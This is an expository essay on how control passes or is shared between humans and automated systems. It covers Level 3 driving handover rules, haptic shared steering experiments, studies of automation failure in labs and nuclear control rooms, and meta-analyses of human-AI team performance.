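Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its screen showed technicians that no dose had been delivered. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. If she is right that people are quickest to blame the operator when the facts are unclear, an early and reliable record of who had control would help.

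### A handover step by step

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets detailed rules for such a handover. It covers automated lane keeping, a form of Level 3 driving in which a car steers and controls its speed on a motorway without further input from the driver. The regulation is meant to ensure that the driver gets control back only when ready to use it.

The system is off each time the driver starts the car, and only a deliberate action can turn it on. The driver must be belted into the driver's seat and available to take over. The system must have passed its self-check and have no fault that affects safety, and the device that records its interactions with the driver must be working. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, and conditions such as the weather must be suitable. If any of these conditions is no longer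 met, the car must normally signal the driver to take over.

While it drives, the car must have detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver could respond, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car must ask the driver to take over.

The regulation calls the car's request for the driver to take over a transition demand. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. For something unexpected, such as roadworks or a fallen load, it must come as soon as the car detects the problem. The driver gets a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and any film playing on the car's own screen stops, though a film on the driver's phone keeps playing. Within four seconds the warnings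 must become stronger and, if the car is moving, include something the driver can feel. The car keeps driving itself throughout the demand.

If the driver still has not responded to the demand to take over, the car begins a fallback called a minimum risk manoeuvre. This normally starts at least ten seconds after the demand, but a severe failure can trigger it immediately. The car turns on its hazard lights and brakes, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It stops in its lane or, if it can change lanes safely, somewhere better, such as the hard shoulder. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and then needs at least another 160 metres to stop at that rate. It therefore needs more than half a kilometre of usable road after the demand, and must brake harder if it detects an obstacle within that distance.

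The driver can end automated driving by steering or by pressing the control that started it, which must be protected against accidental presses. Braking or accelerating also works if the driver is holding the wheel. After a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel is enough, but the car must confirm that the driver is attentive before it releases control, for instance by checking that their eyes are on the road or the mirrors. The car may not then switch to a lesser mode that continues to steer or control the speed. Without this ban, a driver could take over from Level 3 and unknowingly end up supervising Level 2.

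The separation is not complete. A driver who brakes without holding the wheel overrides the car's speed control and triggers a transition demand, but the system stays active. After a takeover, the car may fade out its steering support to ease the driver back into driving. The driver can normally override the system, but the car may weaken or suppress an input that it calculates would cause an imminent collision. The regulation's drafters seem to have accepted a few seconds of shared control to make the handover safer.

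The original regulation allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres per hour. An amended version, in force since January 2023, raised the limit to 130, but above 60 the car must be able to change lanes during its fallback manoeuvre. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists four later supplements, up to mid-2025, which leave the handover sequence in place and deal with matters such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and the roads on which cars may change lanes.

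In June 2026, the same UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A related proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they were already approved under the new rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, further supplements that go to a vote in March 2027 concern safety management and how manufacturers and national authorities deal with systems used in several countries.

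### Who is responsible after the handover

Regulation 157 governs how carmakers build these systems, but national law determines who can be prosecuted. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to make legal responsibility pass at the same time as control.

The Act applies to vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. To qualify, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or monitoring it so they can intervene immediately. This rules out Level 2 cars. The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

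Some authorised cars will need a person on board who can take over, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. If the car runs a red light, regulators take the matter up with the company behind the system, and can fine it or withdraw its authorisation. The user-in-charge still has other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

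When the car issues a transition demand, a set transition period begins. The user's immunity lasts until they take control or the period ends, and responsibility then returns to them even if they have not touched the wheel. This satisfies the rule about ability only if the period is long enough for the user to get ready. The Act therefore requires the car to give enough time, keep driving safely in the meantime and deal safely with a user who does not respond.

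Other cars will make journeys with no user-in-charge. Anyone inside is a passenger, and a licensed operator has to oversee the trip and deal with problems such as a breakdown.

Most of this has not yet been tested in practice. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it would allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. In December 2025 it began collecting evidence on the detailed rules. On that timetable, the scheme for private cars is not yet open in late 2026, and no court has had to decide whether a particular transition period was long enough.

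### Patriot and AEGIS

Formal rules about who decides may not match practice. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both can track and fire at aircraft and missiles, and they offer much the same modes. In the most manual mode, a person identifies each target. In a middle mode, the system picks out threats and a person decides whether to fire. In the most automatic mode, the system fires automatically, but a person can stop it.

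The Army and Navy used similar equipment differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Reviewers later criticised the training for emphasising rote drills over judgement. Patriot's good performance in the 1991 Gulf War also gave its crews a reason to trust it. In the Navy, several qualified sailors helped identify a target even when AEGIS could do so alone, and a training manual warned them that the equipment might be faulty.

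During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was in a mode that left the decision to fire to a person, who confirmed the machine's mistake. Formally there was one clear decision-maker, but in practice the crew had left the judgement to the machine.

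An AEGIS crew also made a fatal mistake in 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The crew had the authority to decide, and the system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing. But they were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and under stress they misread the information and reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

The comparison supports Kahn and colleagues' view that doctrine and training can settle who really decides, even when the hardware is similar. It is less useful for judging which approach is safer, because it rests on a few incidents fifteen years apart. The Navy manual they quote also dates from 1991, so its warnings may partly be a response to the *Vincennes* disaster. For supporters of traded control, the lesson is that an organisation has to train the person named as decision-maker to make the decision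 and leave them enough time to do it.

### A clear line and an unready driver

The Patriot crews were at their posts and watching the system. A driver who has been watching a film is less ready to take over, and a legal line between machine and human control does not make that driver alert. Even trained professionals can receive control at a clearly marked moment and fail to use it. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and an alarm sounded. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. When the other tried to take over, neither could feel through the controls what his colleague was doing. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

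The pilots were slow to understand the aircraft's condition, although alarms had signaled that the autopilot was off. Elish adds that, under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take control. By that standard, the handover to the crew of Flight 447 was not a malfunction, so the only failure that could be found was the pilots'.

Supporters of traded control can reply that a good design does not depend on the person being ready. Under Regulation 157, if a driver sleeps through every warning, the car should stop by itself. The reply is strong when this fallback works, and it brings their position close to Young and Stanton's, since the driver is no longer the final safeguard. But stopping in a live motorway lane is dangerous, which helps to explain why the faster systems must be able to change lanes. Under the regulation, a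 car may also fall short of the requirements after a severe failure, and it then has only to aim for a safe transfer of control to the driver. Safety then depends heavily on how quickly and how well drivers respond, which experiments can measure.

A harder case is a machine that fails to detect that it has reached its limits. If a car's sensors miss an obstacle, the car has no reason to request a takeover or start a fallback. It then crashes even though it was clear that the car alone had control. A driver watching the road might have stepped in, but a driver using a Level 3 system may be reading instead.

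The Act would at least spare that driver the blame, and the threat of penalties gives manufacturers a reason to find such faults, but that does not help the person the car hits. A better defence is that the machine, like a driverless car, need only be safer than a human driver, even counting the failures it does not detect. Regulation 157 requires the car to avoid any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. Where the regulation sets no specific test, the car must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

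Motorways are the easiest place to meet such a standard, because they have no cyclists or oncoming traffic and a carmaker can list many of the reasons for a takeover in advance. In a city, the designer cannot predict how many seconds a driver will have to take over, so there may be no safe moment to hand over control.

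## The case for sharing control continuously

If a designer cannot predict how many seconds a driver will have to take over, one answer is to keep the driver driving at all times. Supporters of shared control accept that the middle of the automation scale is dangerous when the person only watches, but they think it is the right place to be as long as the person and the machine both keep acting.

Experience in aviation gives this view some support. According to the University of Michigan's *It's the Transitions…!* (2019), a short description of a research project on steering, performance tends to break down at transitions and in unusual conditions, not in routine operation. Operators have trouble when a system changes its level of automation, acts in a way nobody has explained, or returns control without enough warning. If the person and the machine always steer together, fewer transitions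 can go wrong.

In his debate with de Winter, Abbink pointed out that drivers who remain responsible for the car should not be doing anything else, so they lose little by keeping both hands on the wheel. Shared control can also use equally capable software, because a program that calculates a steering angle can either turn the wheel by itself or press against the driver's hands.

### A force on the wheel

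Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, drew four requirements from earlier research. People should always remain in control, but be able to feel or start smooth shifts in authority. They should get continuous feedback about what the automation is doing and where its limits are, interact with it continuously, and perform better or work less hard as a result. Abbink and colleagues think haptic control, which works through touch, can meet all four by applying forces to the controls. In a car, a motor and the driver both apply force to the steering wheel, and the wheel's position still determines where the car goes.

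The software works in two steps. It uses sensor data to calculate a target steering angle, then converts the difference between the target and the actual angle into a torque, or turning force, measured in newton-metres (N·m). Griffiths and Gillespie, whose 2005 experiments Abbink and colleagues discuss, compared this to a spring that pulls the wheel towards a moving home position. In its simplest form:

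total torque = driver's torque + machine's torque

machine's torque = K × (target angle − actual angle)

The gain, K, is the stiffness of the spring and sets the machine's authority. If K is zero, the driver steers without help. If K is so large that nobody can turn the wheel against the spring, the steering is in effect automatic. Designers can choose any value in between.

A driver's arms also behave roughly like a spring, because people tense their muscles to hold a position and relax to let it go. Suppose a car is drifting to the right in its lane. The machine's target is 4 degrees to the left, but the driver has not noticed the drift and is holding the wheel straight. The machine's stiffness is 0.5 N·m per degree. The wheel turns until the two torques balance, and where it stops depends on how stiffly the driver holds it:

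| What the driver does | Driver's stiffness (N·m per degree) | Where the wheel settles | Torque from each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxes and gives way | 0.1 | 3.3° left | 0.3 N·m |
| Holds the wheel normally | 0.5 | 2.0° left | 1.0 N·m |
| Tenses, having seen a cyclist on the left | 2.0 | 0.8° left | 1.6 N·m |

The numbers are invented and leave out the road's force on the wheel. The wheel settles at an average of the two angles, weighted by stiffness. *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (2020) includes the road as a third source of torque and also ties authority to stiffness. Drivers gain authority by tensing opposing muscles in their arms, and the automation does so by increasing its own stiffness.

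Designers usually cap the machine's torque as well. The motor described in *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) could produce 70 N·m, but the experimenters limited the guidance to 5 N·m. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, 5 N·m feels like a 2.7-kilogram weight hanging from the rim, while 70 N·m would feel like 38 kilograms. Drivers could overrule the guidance at any time by pushing harder.

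Abbink and colleagues also built an accelerator pedal that became stiffer as the car ahead got closer. A pedal needs more care than a steering wheel because nobody can accelerate if the pedal is too stiff to press, whereas a motor that overpowers the driver at the wheel can still steer the car.

### What the guidance does for drivers

In Griffiths and Gillespie's experiments, steering guidance improved lane following by at least 30 per cent and reduced the demand on drivers' eyes by about 29 per cent. In a later simulator experiment, 42 drivers steered through bends. With guidance, they reversed the direction of the wheel 16 per cent less often than when unaided, and their largest deviation from the intended path fell by 11 per cent. An automatic controller working alone was more accurate, reducing the largest deviation by 35 per cent. Abbink argues for guidance on the ground that it keeps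 drivers involved, so that they can cope when the machine fails.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested steering support in a simulator, both in normal driving and when the support failed. Each of 32 people made five drives of about seven minutes on a winding single-lane road, at a fixed 100 kilometres per hour and with a different kind of support each time. One version pushed the wheel only when the car was heading more than half a metre from the centre of the lane. Another guided the driver continuously, and a third did so with twice the gain. Near the end of each drive, the support switched off without warning 41 metres before a bend. The researchers compared how people drove that bend with how they drove an identical one earlier.

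| Support | Average distance from lane centre | Largest distance in the earlier bend | Largest distance in the bend after switch-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 cm | 44 cm | 46 cm |
| Only beyond half a metre | 21 cm | 42 cm | 46 cm |
| Continuous | 16 cm | 34 cm | 56 cm |
| Continuous, double gain | 14 cm | 27 cm | 68 cm |

Drivers steered best with strong guidance, but they steered worst after it stopped because they had adjusted to a force that was no longer there. This after-effect faded quickly. The support that acted only beyond half a metre did not produce it, since drivers were steering unaided nearly all the time.

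The researchers thought the after-effects were less dangerous than driving without continuous guidance. Even in the bend after the strong guidance failed, drivers came no closer, on average, than 3.7 seconds from crossing the edge of the lane, while unaided drivers came within 2.4 seconds at some point in the main part of the drive. But the main part lasted more than six minutes, so unaided drivers had many more chances to come close to the edge. In the same bend, they kept a margin of 5.2 seconds.

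The strong guidance also had the drawback that drivers could stop steering. If a driver let go of the wheel completely, the car still stayed within 16 centimetres of the centre on average, which was better than the typical driver managed unaided. Some participants resisted the guidance, and others almost released the wheel, which meant they were supervising the machine again rather than sharing control with it.

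Abbink cites a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues in which the sensors failed silently just before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed in their lane, but every driver who had been using full automation ran off the road. De Winter replied that a complete failure at the worst possible moment is rare. Together, the two experiments show that when support fails before a bend, people who have been sharing control do much better than people who have handed it over, but worse than people who never had strong guidance.

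Drivers may also respond to the extra safety by driving faster. In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (2017), Melman and colleagues let people choose their own speed and found that continuous guidance made them drive 7 kilometres per hour faster on average. At roughly 106 kilometres per hour, that adds about 14 per cent to the braking distance. When the guidance faded towards manual steering at high speed, drivers did not speed up, and they still kept to the lane better than unaided drivers.

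Most of this evidence comes from simulators, though 16 people have driven a real vehicle with three kinds of haptic support on a private test circuit. Two of the three shortened the vehicle's excursions from its lane and reduced the large swerves of distracted drivers. The bigger weakness is the lack of long-term evidence. Abbink and colleagues admit that researchers have hardly studied long-term trust, dependence on the system or retention of skill, and that in most experiments they compare guidance with manual driving and assume that the automation makes no mistakes. De Winter added that, in studies of how people learn movements, physical guidance often does not help and may hinder learning. Keeping their hands on the wheel may therefore not be enough to preserve drivers' skill if the motor makes the corrections.

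### Common ground in the debate

Petermeijer concluded from the debate that the choice between traded and shared control depends on how complex the environment is. On a quiet motorway, where a capable machine can request a takeover early, drivers make few mistakes and traded control works well, especially if the car can bring itself to safety. On a moderately complex road, the machine reaches its limits without warning. Shared control works better there because the driver already has their hands on the wheel and can correct an error as it happens.

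Abbink expected drivers to have to switch off even shared control and drive unaided in the most complex settings, such as a city centre full of cyclists and pedestrians. This is an awkward concession for supporters of sharing, because it brings back a handover in the conditions where he thinks handovers are most dangerous. Still, a driver who has been steering all along should find the handover easier than one who has been reading.

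Petermeijer's ranking is a hypothesis. He drew curves of expected performance for manual, shared and traded control, and said that their shapes would change as machines improved. Few experiments have directly compared shared and traded control using the same steering software. In one that did, the car's planned path on a test track ran uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Those with shared control steered further away from it against the force of the wheel, and the automation stayed on. They preferred sharing, though the opposing force could be annoying. This result supports sharing for small corrections, but it doesn't show where moderate complexity begins or ends.

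Petermeijer also warned that long-term users of guidance might keep their hands on the wheel while their minds are elsewhere, though there was little evidence for or against this.

### High automation with high human control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejects the trade-off between automation and human control that Sheridan and Verplank's scale of levels seems to imply. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he puts automation on one axis and human control on another, so a design can score high on both.

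A bicycle gives its rider a lot of control and has little automation. An airbag is the reverse, because nobody has time to decide whether to inflate it. A phone camera has a lot of both: it adjusts the aperture, focuses and compensates for a shaking hand, while its owner frames the picture and chooses the moment. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the owner can correct it by tapping the screen.

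Shneiderman treats a car as a collection of smaller automated tasks. The automatic transmission changes gear, and anti-lock brakes keep the tyres gripping when the driver brakes hard. Cruise control holds a speed the driver has chosen. Newer functions help with parking, following a lane and avoiding collisions. Each can reduce the driver's work without taking over the whole journey, and designers can improve one without waiting for a fully self-driving car. He judged that the self-driving cars of 2020 had plenty of automation but too little human control, and proposed a car with high levels of both as a goal for 2040.

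Shneiderman and Abbink both want an active driver, but their approaches differ. Abbink likes to compare shared control to riding a horse, where the rider and the animal learn about each other through the reins. Shneiderman does not want designers to think of computers as partners or teammates. Most of his examples also give the person and the machine different decisions, which is closer to what Inagaki calls partitioning than to shared control in the narrow sense. He says cruise control gives drivers better control of their speed, but in this debate it counts as traded control.

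The framework works best where a person can state a goal and leave the details to the machine. It helps less when both act on the same quantity at the same moment. In the steering example, the driver's share of the final angle was 17 per cent when relaxed, 50 per cent with a normal grip and 80 per cent when tense, and the machine's share was the rest. A wheel can have only one angle, so when the driver and machine disagree, more influence for one means less for the other, and someone still has to decide whose choice prevails.

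Shneiderman gives the example of a pain-relief pump. A patient squeezes a trigger for more medicine, and software could use sensor data to choose a suitable dose. The patient has a good deal of control, but a lockout of typically six to ten minutes prevents another dose too soon. Requests during the lockout have no effect, because the designers and doctors decided in advance that the limit would override them.

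### When sharing becomes a conflict

A light opposing force is useful in shared control because it lets the driver feel that the machine has a different target. It becomes a control conflict when the driver and the machine keep pushing towards incompatible goals. The most common example is a lane change, when a lane-keeping system pulls the car back to the centre of its lane as the driver tries to leave it.

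Averaging can even produce an action that neither party would choose. Suppose a box falls off a lorry, and the driver tries to steer 5 degrees to the left of it while the machine tries to steer 5 degrees to the right. If both are equally stiff, the wheel stays straight and the car hits the box. Griffiths and Gillespie saw a milder version of this problem. When they put obstacles in the path their system was following, drivers with guidance worked harder and hit more obstacles than unaided drivers did.

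If the driver and machine disagree about steering and both double their stiffness, the wheel stays at the same angle and both torques double. Abbink and colleagues suggest that a machine should stiffen its side of the wheel in critical situations, much as people tense their arms. If both stiffen in response to the same disagreement, the driver can end up struggling against the machine when a quick response matters most.

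Even mild conflicts with the guidance can discourage drivers from using it, and they get none of its benefits if they switch it off. In a 2017 study of systems in production cars, Kidd and colleagues found that drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because the steering forces were uncomfortable.

### Deciding who wins

Designers can avoid averaging by selecting one party's command. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Cimolino and Graham, 2022) surveys 55 systems in which people and software control something together, from video games to surgical robots. It classifies 42 as combining the two commands, including all eight surgical systems, and 13 as selecting one. Some powered wheelchairs select one command, so if the user steers towards traffic, the software may substitute a turn along the pavement. This prevents a bad compromise, but the machine then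 makes the final decision, and for that moment the arrangement is much closer to traded control.

In cars, Abbink and colleagues want the driver to have final authority. The simplest way to guarantee this is to cap the machine's torque. But guidance gentle enough for any driver to overrule may be too weak to save a driver who is steering badly, as De Winter's emergency-steering figures clearly showed.

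A better solution is to prevent the disagreement. Abbink and colleagues designed a system that switches its target to the next lane when the driver pushes firmly enough and the surroundings allow it. The driver feels something like a small hill between the lanes, and using the indicator makes the hill less steep. In the experiment, drivers changed lanes comfortably and kept the benefits of lane-keeping support.

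For a sudden obstacle, they made the wheel less stiff around the angle that led straight into it. In very urgent cases, the wheel could push away from that angle, so the driver had to make an effort to keep heading for the obstacle. The driver chose which way to go round, and the guidance then helped complete the manoeuvre. In a simulator, this reduced crashes compared with unaided steering, and drivers responded at least a tenth of a second sooner, in which time a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels nearly three metres. This design also avoids the problem of the fallen box, because the machine does not commit to one side before the driver does.

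### Shifting authority

Many designers vary the gain because a fixed one is a compromise between help that is too weak and help that is too hard to resist. One method raises the gain as the car gets closer to leaving its lane. In a study with 14 drivers, this kind of guidance kept the car in its lane about as well as constantly stiff guidance, with less opposing force and a lower workload.

The driver's behaviour can also set the gain. In a flight simulator based on the horse-riding idea, the pilot normally flew with "loose reins", which left most of the authority with the automation. A firm, sustained push on the stick switched to "tight reins" and gave the pilot more authority. *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020) treats the adjustment as an optimisation problem. It uses a motor that the driver can always push back, with a stiffness roughly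 matched to the driver's arms.

Inferring a driver's intentions from their muscles is difficult. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* estimated grip strength from electrical activity in the forearm and tested opposite rules for a double lane change. When the grip exceeded a set level, one version cut the automation's gain to zero and another raised it to its full value. Both rules make sense because a tight grip may mean that the driver has chosen a different path and needs the machine to yield, or that the driver is struggling and needs more help.

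Danger is just as ambiguous, because a car near the edge of its lane may need more help from the machine if the driver is drifting, but less if faulty automation is steering it off the road. *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation* (Huang, Lv and colleagues, 2021) addresses the second case. The command that reaches the car is the sum of the human and machine inputs, as in the steering formula. The software predicts where the machine's possibly faulty command would put the car half a second later, then scores the risk of leaving a safe area or hitting another vehicle. As the risk rises, the software lowers the limit on the machine's authority, and the driver has to supply more of the control.

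The method tests the machine's command separately, which avoids attributing the machine's errors to the driver. It also replaces a sudden handover with a gradual one. But half a second is only 14 metres at 100 kilometres per hour, so the driver must already be paying attention and ready to steer. The method also relies on sensors to locate the lane and the other cars. It can detect a faulty steering motor, but if a camera misreads the road, the same error may affect both the steering and the risk calculation, and the machine may keep full authority while steering the wrong way.

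## Do a human and a machine together do worse than either alone?

Young and Stanton assume that a system performs better when a person stays in active control of it. De Winter's figures on emergency steering suggest the opposite, at least for a few seconds. Whether either is right depends on how many of the machine's mistakes the person corrects and how many new ones the person adds.

### What a checker removes and adds

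Suppose a machine makes decisions one at a time and a person checks each of them. The machine errs with probability p. When it errs, the person catches and corrects the error with probability c. When it is right, the person wrongly overrides it with probability f. The pair can therefore go wrong in two ways:

joint error = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

The machine alone errs with probability p, so the person helps only if

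pc > (1 − p)f

The left side is the rate at which the person removes errors, and the right side is the rate at which the person adds them. Take a checker who catches half of the machine's errors (c = 0.5) and wrongly overrides one correct output in 10,000 (f = 0.0001). Over 10,000 decisions, the value of this checker depends on how good the machine is:

| Machine's error rate (p) | Errors by the machine alone | Removed by the checker | Added by the checker | Errors by the pair |
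|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 51 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

With the best machine, the pair makes about 1.5 errors for every one the machine makes alone. Few people are as careful as this checker, who would still have to halve the rate of false overrides, from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, for the pair to match the machine alone. The table also keeps c at one half throughout, which overstates the checker's performance if the automation conundrum is right, because c would then fall as the machine improves.

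Error counts can mislead if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If a missed machine error does harm A and a spoiled correct output does harm B, the checker is worth having when pcA exceeds (1 − p)fB. In the last row of the table, that means A must be more than twice B. In a control room, shutting down a plant that has no fault wastes a day's production, but missing a real fault may lose the plant, so an operator could increase the total number of errors and still be worth having as a checker.

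The same formula explains de Winter's steering estimate. Under strong guidance, the estimate was 55 collisions in 1,000 emergencies, although the machine steered wrongly in only ten. Drivers must have spoiled about 5 per cent of the 990 good manoeuvres, regardless of how many of the ten bad ones they corrected. Under weak guidance, they must have spoiled more than a fifth.

### When the automation fails in a laboratory

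Human factors researchers have mostly studied a related problem, how well people cope after automation fails. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. They varied how much of the deciding the system did, then made it fail. People who had relied on more automation were less aware of the situation and took longer to make decisions by themselves. Those who had kept part of the decision did better than those who had handed over all of it. Workload did not differ reliably between the levels, and Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who read an answer may not take in the situation as they would if they worked it out themselves.

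Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested 30 people on a task in which the situation kept changing. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated the options together than when either did so alone. Having the computer carry out the actions improved performance most while the automation worked, but made recovery worse when it failed.

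Experiments like these are small, and their results don't always agree. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 of them. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended it against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Most of the original papers did not report the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used ranks. For each experiment, it ordered the conditions from least to most automated and checked whether a measure such as performance followed the same order. A correlation of +1 means the measure rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

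| Measure | Average rank correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload | −0.24 |

Wickens and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure was steepest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this step, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, although the second figure seems to rest on only two experiments. If that figure holds up, it supports Young and Stanton's idea of using a car's radar to inform the driver instead of working the brakes.

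The lumberjack effect compares more automation with less, so it does not show that people and machines do worse together than apart. It is also based on ranks, which give the direction of a difference but not its size. Suppose that extra automation raises routine success from 95 to 99 per cent and cuts success after a machine failure from 80 to 40 per cent. The extra automation still gives better results overall if the machine fails in fewer than one case in 11. If mishandling a failure does a hundred times as much harm as a routine mistake, the machine has to fail in fewer than about one case in 1,000. A designer therefore needs to know the failure rate and the harm from each kind of mistake, as well as the correlation.

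### Nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to experts doing complicated work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. With more automation, routine performance improved in one of those four, got worse in another, and showed no effect in the other two. None found a loss of awareness or worse performance after a failure. The evidence is thin in either direction, since one of the four had six participants and another had three in each condition.

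*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) revisits four nuclear simulator studies from 1998 to 2009. In the latest study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers expected many cases of operators falling out of the loop. They screened the recordings, logs and interviews and found 17 probable episodes, but experts on the process reviewed these and did not find the expected loss of performance.

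In one of two experiments from 2002, software helped people carry out written operating procedures. More automation made routine work faster but did not change awareness, workload or the handling of failures. This matches the lumberjack effect's prediction that automation improves routine performance, but not its prediction that people then handle failures worse. Most participants seem to have been engineers working alone, so the study is weak evidence about professional crews.

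*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) is based on the other 2002 experiment, in which licensed crews worked with four degrees of procedure automation. The crews' awareness rose as automation increased, although it had been predicted to fall. Jamieson and Skraaning did not observe the predicted effects on workload or on performance after a failure.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

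- The fault was in the plant, where a valve failed to close, while the procedure software went on working. An aid that works can be expected to help people manage a fault.
- The measure of awareness asked operators how important various readings were, and an operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators' own ratings of whether they had been out of the loop did follow the lumberjack pattern.
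- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

The first objection matters most here. Operators often do have to handle a plant fault with the help of software, so the experiment was realistic, but it could not measure c, the chance that a person catches the machine's own mistake. The small sample is also a serious weakness, because a study with eight crews can easily miss a real effect. Every scenario involved a valve stuck open, so the crews may have expected it after the first one. Wickens and colleagues, for their part, agreed that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in realistic settings and called its application to such settings an open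 issue. Nobody yet knows how far professional training protects people from the effect.

### Do levels of automation predict anything?

This exchange draws on an older argument about whether levels of automation are useful at all. David Kaber, who had run the 1999 experiment with Endsley, conceded that results varied from one experiment to the next. He wanted finer scales, but thought designers should keep using the existing ones in the meantime because they were handy and nothing better was available. In the National Academies' summary of his and Endsley's defence, a scale gives a precise meaning to "semi-autonomous", lets researchers vary automation systematically and measure the effects on people, and need not be static, since a system can change level while it runs. Designers also have to decide how much to automate, whatever they call the choice.

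Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a handy model with poor predictive value could mislead people who design dangerous plants. Such research had gone on for more than 65 years, and they suspected that the concept was faulty and that more data would not fix it. They cited a report for the American aviation regulator, which found that several airlines had based policies on a simple ladder of levels and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off in many combinations, and these combinations do not form an order from less automation to more. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience had found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

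Jamieson and Skraaning ran into the same difficulty in their 1998 study. Experts had classified six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation. When the researchers tried to reproduce the classification from which automatic devices were active and for how long, they could justify almost any answer, depending on the formula.

A level of automation is a reasonable shorthand for what the person still has to do, and the difference between a machine that informs and one that acts seems to matter. But two machines at the same level can have quite different values of p, c and f, so a designer who wants to know whether adding a person will help has to measure those values.

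### People who take advice from AI

Most of the experiments on automation failure did not test the machine alone, but research on AI advice often does. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) started with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported results for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, contained 106 experiments and gave 370 comparisons.

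Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which measures them in standard deviations. On average, the human and AI together did better than the human alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23.

That baseline is slightly unfair to the combinations. The higher of two noisy scores is more likely to have been inflated by luck, and an organisation doesn't always know in advance whether its staff or its software will be better at a new task. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case.

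Much of the variation depended on who was better to begin with. Where the person alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI alone beat the person, adding the person made things worse, by 0.54. One set of experiments shows the difference clearly, because it used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
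|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

With the hotel reviews, people must have wrongly overruled the AI four more times in every 100 than they rightly overruled it. With the birds, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Someone who does little better than chance on hotel reviews has no sound basis for overruling a program that does much better.

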